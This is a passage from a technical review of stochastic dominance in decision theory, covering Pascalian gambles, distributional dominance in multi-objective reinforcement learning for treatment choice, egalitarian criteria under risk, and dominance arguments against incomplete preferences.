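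*Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* gives a rule of thumb for choosing between surely saving some lives and a small chance of saving an astronomical number. To dominate, the long shot needs a probability of roughly the number of lives surely saved divided by the width of the range that holds the middle half of the background. Tarsney thinks that a planner who cares about all the value in the universe should use a width of at least a billion lives. With a width of a billion, the long shot needs a probability of about one in a billion to dominate saving one life, and about one in a million to dominate saving a thousand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold $10^{52}$ lives. A $10^{-30}$ chance of securing them is worth $10^{22}$ lives in expectation, but it is far below both thresholds, so the planner may decline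 it.

Tarsney offers several reasons to expect a wide background with thick tails. The universe extends beyond the part we can observe, its size has no known upper limit, and nobody knows how many beings live in it or how well they fare. Even someone who doubts that the tails are thick should give the possibility some credence, and a mixture of thin-tailed and thick-tailed distributions has thick tails.

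The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Suppose a policy helps insects, and the planner is unsure whether insects can suffer. Whether they can affects both the policy's payoff and the value of every other place with insects, so the two are correlated. The correlation doesn't matter if the policy dominates its rival whether or not insects can suffer. But if one policy is better when they can and the other when they can't, the theorem no longer guarantees dominance, and the opening example shows how correlation can prevent it.

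### Dominance as a complete decision theory

Most decision theorists agree that a choice is permissible only if no available option stochastically dominates it. Tarsney proposes that any choice meeting this condition is permissible, so a planner needs no other rule.

The standard axioms of expected utility are weaker than people often suppose, which is part of the case for dominance. They allow any increasing utility function of the number of lives saved, so someone can satisfy them all and still prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this preference by adding *ex ante* Pareto, but then a planner who adds up lives linearly must pursue even a tiny chance of saving lives if the number is large enough. With enough background uncertainty, dominance requires the planner to choose the 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000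 lives, but does not require the pursuit of every such tiny chance.

Dominance also handles infinite expectations better than expected-value maximisation does. The St. Petersburg game pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a planner who maximises expected value should give up any finite sum to play. The dominance rule permits the planner to take a sure 100 instead. If a second version of the game pays 1 more in every case, the rule requires the planner to prefer it, although both versions have the same infinite expectation. Tarsney also applies the rule to outcomes that nobody can rank (discussed in a later section), though Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the usual definition needs repair for such outcomes.

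Someone in the same online discussion objects that dominance permits terrible gambles when there is no background uncertainty. For example, the choice might be between a sure loss of 10 and an even chance of losing $10^{20}$ or nothing. The sure loss doesn't dominate, because the gamble has a better chance of losing nothing, so both are permissible. Very little background uncertainty is needed to exclude the gamble. A Laplace background that stays within about 45 units of its centre 95 per cent of the time is enough. That makes the rule safe enough for a planner who counts all the value in the universe. But the gamble seems unreasonable even in a world with no background uncertainty, and a complete theory should explain why.

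### People whom the choice does not affect

The main objection to Tarsney's view is that it makes what someone should choose depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. As Tarsney acknowledges, whether someone must take a risk to save lives here can depend on their uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies. The answer depends on how wide this uncertainty is, since adding a fixed amount to the background value changes nothing.

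The commenter who devised the coin example thinks this undermines one of the main reasons for being a utilitarian. People whose prospects stay the same whichever option is chosen drop out of the comparison in Harsanyi's weighted sum, but under dominance of the total their prospects can determine what is permissible. The commenter asks why we should add up utilities at all if we accept that.

Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. Suppose that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a thick-tailed distribution with a scale of 10,000, so that the safe option no longer guarantees 100 years. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching 100 happy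 years, or any other total. It is hard to see why Methuselah should still choose the safe option. Tarsney argues that, for a utilitarian, it makes no difference whether the random years belong to Methuselah or to strangers in another galaxy.

The story is convincing for Methuselah, who will live through the combined total. Extending it to strangers will persuade only those who already agree that a planner should care about the distribution of the total. Someone who thinks that a policy must be justified to the people it affects will say that the strangers' luck gives those people no reason to change their minds.

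The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a further difficulty, which Russell discusses. Suppose Methuselah could look inside the box before choosing. Any number he found would be a fixed amount added to both options, so either choice would be permissible again. He must therefore take the gamble while he doesn't know the number, even though he knows that he would be free to refuse it whatever the number turned out to be. Wilkinson imagines years of research into the welfare of people in the ancient Indus Valley. Whatever it found, the research would remove a planner's obligation to gamble.

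Wilkinson uses this oddity to argue for fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability, however small, there is some finite prize such that a chance of it with that probability is better than the sure good. The argument relies on a principle of reflection, on which a prospect isn't better than another before we know the answer to a question if it wouldn't be better given any possible answer. But Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism were true, we could build a game like St. Petersburg that is better than every one of its own prizes. If two games of this kind are independent and the second has slightly better prizes, the second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. Yet whatever prize the second game pays, that prize is worse than a chance to play the first. By the reflection principle,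 the second game is therefore not better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

Giving up dominance to protect unaffected people is not an easy solution, because dominance conflicts with full separability. Under separability, adding the same background to two prospects never changes which is better. In the earlier example, the two people with infinite expected utilities each have a better prospect under policy 1. By separability, we can improve the first person's prospect and then the second's, so policy 1 should be better overall. But policy 2 has the larger total in every case. Russell concludes that if only the number of happy lives matters, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let distant people affect the choice.

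This weakens the objection to Tarsney but does not remove it, because the proof relies on prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. When prospects have only finitely many, a planner can satisfy both separability and dominance by maximising the expected total. Tarsney's rule violates separability even in these ordinary cases.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that separability for finite prospects also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose one policy has a 98 per cent chance of creating a huge number of happy lives, and another has a 1 per cent chance, in different circumstances, of creating a thousand. The first is clearly better. Suppose also that a distant galaxy will contain a thousand happy lives in exactly the circumstances where the first policy succeeds. By separability, the first policy is still better. Counting the distant lives, this means that a 98 per cent chance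 of a huge number is better than a 99 per cent chance of a thousand. By the same reasoning, a 97 per cent chance of a far larger number is better still, and so on down to any tiny probability. The argument works by correlating distant people's fortunes with the local outcomes, as the coin did in the opening example.

A planner can avoid this conclusion in other ways. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists stochastic dominance, bounded utilities and ignoring small probabilities as alternatives. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because stochastic dominance doesn't rank extreme gambles below safe options either. It permits a planner to give up saving a thousand lives for a $10^{-30}$ chance of saving $10^{52}$.

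## Choosing a treatment when the trade-offs are unknown

Correlation also matters when one person cares about two things. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, imagine a patient who wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. Each outcome has a score for efficacy and a score for comfort. Treatment A has an equal chance of giving (1, 0), which cures the patient but leaves them miserable, or (0, 1), which is comfortable but doesn't work. Treatment B gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. A has the higher average score on both goals, 0.5 to 0.45. But this patient wants a balance, and their utility is the product of the two scores. Both outcomes of A are therefore worth 0, while B is worth 0.2025.

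The doctor may not know the patient's utility function when planning begins. A common approach is to compute a list of policies first and let the patient choose from it once the trade-offs are clear. If the list contains only policies that are undominated on averages, it won't include B.

### Average utility and the utility of the average

Let $R$ be the pair of scores that a policy ends up with. Researchers who train systems to pursue several goals at once use two criteria:

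$$\text{scalarised expected returns: } u(E[R]), \qquad \text{expected scalarised returns: } E[u(R)].$$

"Returns" are the total rewards from one run of a policy, and "scalarising" them means turning them into a single number. Scalarised expected returns are the utility of the average result. By this criterion, treatment A scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and beats B. Expected scalarised returns are the average utility of the results, which is ordinary expected utility, and by this criterion B wins. The two criteria always agree if $u$ is a weighted sum.

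*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses a power plant to explain when each criterion fits. If the city limits the plant's emissions over a whole year, clean days make up for dirty ones, so the average matters. If the city fines the plant for every day above a limit, each day counts separately, and the plant should maximise average utility.

Repeated use is not enough to justify the utility of the average. A clinic that gives treatment A to a thousand patients will record an average efficacy and comfort of about 0.5 each, but no patient experiences that average. If they all want a balance, each has a utility of 0. The utility of the average is appropriate only if somebody's utility depends on the average.

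Hayes and colleagues give another medical example, in which a traveller must choose one of five vaccines, each rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. The third vaccine has higher average ratings (3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness) than the first (3.7 and 1.85). But the third has a 20 per cent chance of a safety rating of only 1, while the first's safety rating never falls below 2. A cautious traveller could reasonably want the first, and Hayes and colleagues' method keeps both as options.

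Maximising average utility makes planning harder when a treatment has several stages. Someone who wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort gains more from extra comfort if the treatment is already working well, so the best next step depends on the results so far. The planner must therefore keep a running total of each reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) notes that, as a result, a system that plans this way must still observe its rewards after training.

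### A dominance test for two goals

Röpke and colleagues wanted a list suitable for patients who will be treated only once. For a policy with results $X = (X_1, X_2)$, let $F_X(a,b)$ be the chance that $X_1$ is at most $a$ and $X_2$ is at most $b$. The policy distributionally dominates another policy, with results $Y$, if

$$F_X(a,b) \le F_Y(a,b) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b,$$

and if, for at least one goal taken alone, its prospect stochastically dominates the other policy's.

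For any efficacy threshold and any comfort threshold, the dominating policy must be at least as likely as the other policy to exceed at least one of the two. If either threshold is too high for any policy to exceed, only the other goal matters, so the test includes ordinary stochastic dominance for each goal.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both treatments stay on the list. If both thresholds are 0.45, A always exceeds one of them and B never does. If the thresholds are 0 for efficacy and 1 for comfort, B always exceeds the efficacy threshold and A does so only half the time.

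We can now compare four lists:

- The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates.
- The convex distributional undominated set also leaves out policies that a lottery over other policies dominates, as in the mixture dominance rule for committees.
- The Pareto front contains every policy whose average results are undominated.
- The convex hull contains every policy whose average results no lottery over policies can improve on. It is enough for people whose utility is a weighted sum.

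The distributional undominated set contains the other three, because a policy that distributionally dominates another also has better averages. The convex hull lies inside all the others. The Pareto front and the convex distributional undominated set can each contain policies that the other lacks. Suppose one policy gives (1, 5) for certain, another gives (5, 1) for certain, and a third has an even chance of (1, 3) and (3, 1). The third is on the Pareto front, but a coin toss between the first two distributionally dominates it, so it is not in the convex distributional undominated set.

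### Computing the list

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, DIMOQ, learns the distributional undominated set by trial and error in a simulated problem. The problem has a number of states, and in each state the algorithm chooses an action, receives a reward for each goal, and moves at random to another state. It works as follows:

1. Take random actions and record how often each one leads to each next state.
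2. For every action in every state, create a set to hold possible distributions of the total rewards from then on. These sets start empty.
3. Take an action and observe the rewards and the next state. Collect the distributions for all the actions available there, and delete the dominated ones.
4. Update the set for the action just taken. To do this, pick one surviving distribution for each possible next state, add the immediate reward, and average the results using the probabilities from step 1. Repeat for every combination of picks.
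5. After the last run, collect the distributions in the starting state and delete the dominated ones again.

Checking for dominance is straightforward because each distribution has finitely many possible results, so $F$ changes at only finitely many points. The difficulty is the number of combinations in step 4, which is already 400 with two possible next states and 20 distributions for each. Röpke and colleagues therefore round the results to three decimals and merge similar distributions when a set grows too large, so the final list is an approximation.

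A separate procedure, CDPrune, shortens the list further. For each policy, it uses linear programming to search for mixtures of the other policies whose $F$ is nowhere higher than that policy's, and it maximises the total improvement on the separate goals among those mixtures. If the improvement is positive, CDPrune removes the policy.

In 2023, Röpke and colleagues tested these methods on randomly generated problems with two goals, five of each size, using a single processor core:

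| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Actions per state | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum steps | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Distributional undominated set (policies) | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share left after CDPrune | 95.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
| Share on the Pareto front | 39.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Share on the convex hull | 36.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Average running time | 1 min 21 s | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |

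In the large problems, the Pareto front would leave out more than 96 per cent of the undominated policies. But no patient can compare 639 treatment plans, and CDPrune only halves the number. The computation is also slow, taking almost 28 hours on one of the large problems, which had just 15 states. Röpke and colleagues expect real-world problems to have more structure than random ones, so the lists might be shorter in practice.

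They also show that the longer list can include a policy with higher average utility than any on the Pareto front. In one sample problem, someone whose utility is the product of the two scores gets an average of 34.87 from the best policy on the Pareto front and 49.59 from another policy in the distributional undominated set. That policy is also the best on the list for someone whose utility is the lower of the two scores, with an average of 6.49 against 5.37.

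### The patients whom the guarantee leaves out

Röpke and colleagues prove that a dominating policy has the higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility function of two goals that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} \le 0.$$

This cross-derivative measures how the value of extra comfort changes as efficacy rises. If it is never positive, extra comfort is worth no more when the treatment works than when it fails. Someone with such preferences likes an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at least as much as an even chance of (0, 0) and (1, 1). Economists call this multivariate risk aversion because the person avoids the gamble that contains the worst outcome.

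The guarantee doesn't cover the patient in the opening example, whom Röpke and colleagues use to motivate the method, because comfort is worth more to that patient when the treatment works (the cross-derivative of $x_1 x_2$ is 1).

A calculation from their definitions shows that this can do real harm. Consider two more treatments, each with two equally likely outcomes:

| | Treatment C | Treatment D |
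|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | (0.1, 1) or (1, 0.1) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Average scores | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Chance that at least one score exceeds 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that both scores exceed 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Average product | 0.1 | 0.5 |

C distributionally dominates D. Whatever the thresholds, C has at least as high a chance of exceeding at least one of them, and for each goal alone C offers an even chance of 0.1 or 1, while D offers an even chance of 0 or 1. But the patient prefers D, by 0.5 to 0.1. If these are the only treatments available, the algorithm deletes D, the better one for this patient, before they see the list. Because it deletes dominated distributions at every stage, it can also discard longer plans that would have ended with D.

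Röpke and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix. They compare a policy with a 2/3 chance of (2, 4) and a 1/3 chance of (4, 2) to one with equal chances of (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 4). The first policy's $F$ is never higher, yet someone whose utility is roughly the product of the two values prefers the second. The first policy doesn't quite distributionally dominate the second, because each goal's own prospect is the same under both. If we raise (2, 4) to (2.1, 4) in the first policy, it does dominate, but its average product is still lower (8.3 against 9.3).

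The sample problem above doesn't test the guarantee either, since taking the lower of the two scores is another utility function the guarantee doesn't cover (C and D again score 0.1 and 0.5). The longer list contained a better policy than the Pareto front for both people, but the algorithm might have deleted an even better one.

The test uses only the chance of exceeding at least one threshold. A test based on the chance of exceeding both would suit people who want a balance, but could be wrong for people who are averse to multivariate risk. Hayes and colleagues give both versions and say that either can be used. The two are not equivalent, because C passes the first test against D but fails the second. Hayes and colleagues also mention an existing result for utility functions with a non-negative cross-derivative, which they left for future work. *Multivariate concave and convex stochastic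 dominance* treats the two attitudes separately and describes the resulting forms of dominance as contrasting.

A doctor could learn a lot by asking whether the patient would rather have an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1) or an even chance of (0, 0) and (1, 1). If asking isn't possible, the doctor needs a test that works whichever the patient prefers. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define dominance as a ranking that holds for all non-decreasing utility functions, whatever their cross-derivatives. They describe the distributional undominated set as very close to their own, but under their definition C does not dominate D. Their test is safer but leaves the doctor with a longer list of treatments to choose from.

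### Work since 2023

Cai and colleagues generate a varied set of strictly increasing utility functions and train a separate policy to maximise the average of each, which avoids computing the whole list. They prove that a policy that is best for any such function is undominated in their sense. The training method keeps a running total of the rewards and, at each step, gives the system the resulting change in utility as its training signal, so standard learning software can train the policy.

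They tested 20 policies per method on five simulated tasks. For each task, they drew 100 random requirements for the results and found the policy in each list with the highest chance of meeting each requirement. On a task with a hopping robot, these chances averaged 0.76 for their method and 0.47 for the best of the four rivals. No rival beat their method on any task, although two tied with it on one. This approach scales much better than DIMOQ, but its 20 policies may include none suitable for a patient whose utility function is unlike any of the 20 in the set.

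Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, use a similar library of utility functions to adapt a language model's answers to its users. A user who can't describe their trade-offs in numbers can score a few sample answers, and the system picks the function that best reproduces those scores. A doctor could do the same with descriptions of past treatments.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) states that the distributional undominated set in theory contains all optimal policies under both criteria. This is right for the utility of the average, because the set includes the Pareto front, but D is a counterexample for average utility.

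### Two stakeholders instead of two goals

Now suppose the two numbers are the payoffs of two stakeholders. C still distributionally dominates D, but the case for excluding D is stronger, because both stakeholders prefer C if each cares only about their own payoff. In the treatment case, only the patient has preferences, so a better prospect for comfort is no reason to overrule them. Distributional dominance always implies person-by-person dominance, so *ex ante* Pareto supports every exclusion made by distributional dominance.

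Even so, a planner who wants people to fare equally once the outcome is known may choose D, a choice the test overrides. Under D the two stakeholders always get the same, while under C one always gets ten times as much as the other.

Distributional dominance makes more allowance for a planner who fears a shared disaster. In the first section's example, a shared 60 per cent chance of a good outcome was better for each of two people than a coin toss to decide which of them got it. But distributional dominance does not rank the two policies, because the shared gamble has a 40 per cent chance of leaving both people with nothing. A negative cross-derivative, applied to people, describes this fear. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, doubts that this fear should guide policy. He suggests that it comes from worry about future generations, whom a complete list of stakeholders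 would already include. He also cites Ralph Keeney's observation that avoiding catastrophes in this way means concentrating risk on some individuals.

The objection to Harsanyi's theorem about tossing a coin for an indivisible prize goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In Fleurbaey's version, a prize is worth 4 to whoever gets it, and the planner can give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. If the planner uses the product to express a concern for equality, the two criteria from the treatment example come apart again:

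| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Product of averages | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

*Ex ante* egalitarians apply their concern for equality to people's expected utilities, so they agree with Diamond that the toss is better. *Ex post* egalitarians apply it to the final outcomes and are indifferent, because one person gets 4 and the other 0 either way. Engineers who maximise the utility of averages are often *ex ante* egalitarians if their objectives represent people. *AETDICE* (2026) offers a method for optimising either criterion from recorded data and notes that the function applied to averages usually favours balance.

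Mertens and colleagues compare the criteria in a simulation of three workers who share three toxic jobs. Each worker's score is close to 1 if their monthly dose is well below 400, 0.5 if it is exactly 400, and close to 0 if it is far above. They report that maximising the average utility of each month's doses kept everyone near 400, while maximising the utility of the average doses sacrificed the least experienced worker to protect the other two. However, a month's total dose varies little in this model, so the criteria should nearly agree. The reported difference is probably due more to the learning algorithms, which also differed. By the paper's formula, giving the least experienced worker the most toxic job all month can score more than 1.9 on either criterion, while keeping all three at 400 scores about 1.5, so neither criterion will protect that worker unless the utility function penalises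 sacrificing them.

### Equality before and after the uncertainty resolves

Fleurbaey objects that *ex ante* egalitarians can prefer a policy that they will regret whatever happens. He imagines two possible courses of climate change, one that helps the far north and south and harms the tropics, and one that does the reverse. Both leave a much worse distribution of well-being than no climate change. But since everyone might gain or lose, nobody's expected utility falls, so an *ex ante* egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

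Treatments A and B have the same structure if we read the scores as two people's payoffs. A has the higher product of averages, 0.25 against 0.2025, although the product is 0 in both of its outcomes. Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an adviser who knows what will happen and judges final outcomes as the planner does. The adviser would recommend B in either case. The planner can work this out without the adviser, so choosing A seems irrational.

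This reasoning also counts against Diamond's coin toss, which does not change the final distribution. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, the utilities should include it. Losing after a fair toss would then be better for Bob than losing without having had a chance, and an *ex post* egalitarian could favour the toss as well.

*Ex post* egalitarianism has a different problem. Suppose the planner adds up the square roots of people's utilities, which gives extra weight to those who have less. Two people can each have 1 for certain, or take a gamble in which both get 2.5 or both get 0, with equal chances. Both prefer the gamble, which is worth 1.25 to each of them and leaves them equal either way. But the planner refuses it, because the expected sum of square roots falls from 2 to 1.58. The weighting meant to favour equality has made the planner more averse to risk than either person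 is.

Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each final outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then to maximise the expected value of that level. For two people and the square-root function, the equivalent is

$$e(x_1,x_2) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

If everyone has 2.5, the equivalent is 2.5, so the gamble scores 1.25 and the planner accepts it. Fleurbaey proves that, under three conditions, a planner with a complete ranking of prospects must follow this kind of criterion whenever the expected equivalents differ. First, a policy that gives a better final outcome in every case must be better overall. Second, if everyone is certain to fare equally, the planner must follow their shared expected utility. Third, if there is no risk, a change that benefits everyone must be an improvement.

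The product fails the second condition. It ranks an even chance of both people getting 0.8 or both getting 0 above a sure 0.45 each, although both would prefer the sure 0.45. Taking the square root of the product fixes this.

These criteria can still favour D over C. D scores 0.5 on all of them, because its outcomes are always equal. C scores 0.43 with the square-root formula and 0.32 with the square root of the product. A planner with no aversion to inequality would score C at its average of 0.55 and choose it, and a planner with only a slight aversion would also choose C. Excluding D as a first step is therefore not neutral about fairness, because a planner who cares enough about equality in the final outcome would choose D, against the wishes of both stakeholders.

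Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe the egalitarian's options under Harsanyi's theorem as irrationality and paternalism. Choosing A over B to equalise expected payoffs is an example of irrationality, and choosing D over C is an example of paternalism. Fleurbaey's criterion limits the paternalism to cases where risk creates inequality, but a planner who uses it can seldom evaluate a policy by looking only at the people it affects. The equivalent for a whole population depends on how everyone fares, so the right choice for present and future generations could depend on how well off people were in the past.

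## Two lives that cannot be ranked

The patient in the previous section had definite preferences that the doctor did not know. Other people may have gaps in their preferences that questioning would not fill. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), an early version of *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, describes Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker. Art would give her creative freedom, and banking would give her financial stability and travel. Neither life seems better for her, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, an extra $1,000 of salary would make one of them better, and it doesn't.

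Call the artist's life $a$ and the banker's life $b$, and let $a^+$ and $b^+$ be slightly improved versions. Patricia prefers $a^+$ to $a$ and $b^+$ to $b$, but she can't rank either version of one life against either version of the other.

### A small bonus for one person

In "Take the Sugar" (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare showed that such gaps cause trouble as soon as a coin toss is involved. The puzzle is known as opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, set it out as a choice between two gambles:

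| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | $a$ | $b$ |
| Bonus | $b^+$ | $a^+$ |

Stochastic dominance requires Patricia to prefer the bonus. Both gambles give her a 50 per cent chance of a life at least as good as $a$ and a 50 per cent chance of one at least as good as $b$, but only the bonus gives her any chance of a life as good as $a^+$ or $b^+$. Yet however the coin lands, she does not prefer the life the bonus gives her to the one she would otherwise have had. On heads she gets $b^+$ instead of $a$, and on tails $a^+$ instead of $b$.

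Under statewise maximality, if someone may reasonably lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's in every state, they may also lack a preference for the first gamble over the second. On this principle, Patricia need not prefer the bonus. Hare rejected this conclusion, but Miriam Schoenfield has defended a version of the principle, as have Adam Bales and two colleagues.

One argument for it is that Patricia may defer to a better-informed version of herself. If she could see the coin, she would not prefer the bonus, so she need not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives her $a^+$ on heads and $a$ on tails, and another gives her the reverse. Once she saw the coin, she would certainly not be indifferent between them, but beforehand she should be. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads,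 bet on tails or not bet knows that a better-informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be right not to bet.

The other argument is that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, and the bonus can't lead to an outcome that Patricia prefers. One way to make this precise is to ignore every state in which the two outcomes are unranked and decide by the rest. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads in a circle, using three gambles with three equally likely states:

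| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | $a^+$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| $G_2$ | $a$ | $a^+$ | $b$ |
| $G_3$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a^+$ |

$G_1$ beats $G_2$ in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. In the same way, $G_2$ beats $G_3$ in state 2 and $G_3$ beats $G_1$ in state 3. But all three gambles offer the same chances of the same lives.

Francis and Gustafsson think Patricia should instead look at what she values in each outcome. Suppose banking pays $50,000 more than art and the bonus is $1. On heads, the bonus gamble makes her a banker instead of an artist, so she loses creative freedom and gains $50,001. On tails, she gains the same freedom and loses $49,999. Because heads and tails are equally likely, the gain and loss in freedom cancel out, which leaves an expected gain of $1. She can therefore favour the bonus gamble without knowing how much money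 her freedom is worth.

Suppose a swapped gamble gives Patricia $b$ on heads and $a$ on tails. The bonus gamble is better than the swapped one however the coin lands. So if her preferences are transitive and she doesn't prefer the bonus gamble to the original, she can't regard the original and swapped gambles as equally good. It is hard to see why she wouldn't, since they differ only in which side of the coin leads to which career. Francis and Gustafsson's own argument for taking the bonus relies on transitivity, the sure-thing principle (that states in which two gambles have the same outcome don't affect which is better) and the claim that only the probabilities of outcomes matter when every outcome can be ranked.

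### Two people and one coin

Accepting stochastic dominance settles the puzzle for one person, but a harder one arises with two. Tarsney and colleagues compare these lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | $a$ | $b$ |
| Lottery 1, second person | $b$ | $a$ |
| Lottery 2, first person | $a^+$ | $b$ |
| Lottery 2, second person | $a^+$ | $b$ |

Lottery 2 gives each person an even chance of $a^+$ or $b$, which dominates the even chance of $a$ or $b$ that Lottery 1 gives them. But Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two slightly better-off artists or two bankers. If the two careers are unranked, neither of Lottery 2's outcomes seems better than either of Lottery 1's.

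Two principles are in conflict here:

- Negative Dominance: if no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, then it is not better than the other.
- Personal Good: suppose each possible person has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. If one lottery gives every person at least as high a chance as the other of a life at least as good as any given life, it is at least as good overall. If it also gives someone a higher chance for some life, it is better overall.

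Negative Dominance is much weaker than statewise maximality, because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other, not only those in the same state. It allows the bonus in Hare's puzzle to make an option better, since $a^+$ is better than $a$. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a slightly stronger version, which says that a lottery is better only if one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. The two versions differ only when some outcomes are equally good.

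Under Personal Good, if one option dominates another for each person, it is better overall. The principle is therefore weaker than *ex ante* Pareto applied to expected utilities.

### The proof

Tarsney and colleagues need three further assumptions:

- Richness: any finite group of possible people can have any combination of lives, and a lottery can give any probabilities to the resulting outcomes.
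- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are unranked for that person, the outcomes are unranked overall.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make one person in it slightly better off or slightly worse off, without affecting anyone else, so that it remains unranked against both.

Write $(a,b)$ for the outcome in which the first person gets $a$ and the second gets $b$. The proof improves only one life in Lottery 2:

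1. $(a,a)$ differs from $(a,b)$ in one person's life, and from $(b,a)$ in one person's life. By Incomparability Transmission, it is unranked against both. So is $(b,b)$, for the same reason.
2. By Small Improvements, we can improve one life in $(a,a)$, say the first person's, to get an outcome $(a^+,a)$ that is still unranked against $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. If only a small worsening is possible, the same argument works with the lotteries' roles reversed.
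3. By Richness, there is a Lottery 1 that tosses a coin between $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$, and a Lottery 2 that tosses a coin between $(a^+,a)$ and $(b,b)$.
4. Neither outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.
5. The first person has an even chance of $a^+$ or $b$ under Lottery 2 and of $a$ or $b$ under Lottery 1. The second person has an even chance of $a$ or $b$ under both. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better, which contradicts step 4.

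A sound Pareto principle must require the better outcome to be at least as good for everyone. It therefore does not rank $(a^+,a)$ above $(a,b)$, because $a$ is not at least as good as $b$ for the second person. One might object that $(a^+,a)$ must still be better, since it is better for the first person and worse for nobody. Tarsney and colleagues reply that ranking outcomes this way leads to cycles. The three gambles above form one if we treat the three states as three people: $G_1$ is better than $G_2$ for one person and worse for nobody, and the same holds for $G_2$ over $G_3$ and $G_3$ over $G_1$.

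The result also holds when each person has a complete ranking and only the planner is undecided. Tarsney and colleagues replace the two people with two groups, and the lives $a$ and $b$ with two distributions of lives that the planner can't rank, however everyone else fares. A planner who can't say whether a large gain for the farms outweighs a large loss for the shops may face the same conflict. Someone who thinks that creating an extra person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good may face it too.

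### The cost of keeping Negative Dominance

The earlier example of the committee that could not agree on weights conflicts with Negative Dominance. With all weights admissible, policy C was unranked against A and against B, but a fair coin toss between A and B was better than C. A committee that accepts Negative Dominance can't use the toss to exclude C, since neither possible result of the toss is better than C.

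*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives a one-person example with the same structure. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks. Within the range at stake, how much she values another marble or matchstick doesn't depend on how many she already has, and she is neutral about risk. She is offered two trades, two marbles for four matchsticks or two matchsticks for four marbles, and can't decide whether she would want to make either one. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which trade she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has, so by Negative Dominance she should not prefer the game either.

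At first, Lederman thought it obvious that Mira should not prefer the game. She will never receive the average, and the Hard Game has the same average as a game in which she either wins four of each or loses two of each. A derivation from two weaker premises changed Lederman's mind. The first is that Mira should be indifferent between a gamble and its average when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake. The second is independence, the expected-utility axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes their order.

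The derivation begins with a fair four-sided die. The table gives Mira's gain in matchsticks, then in marbles:

| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

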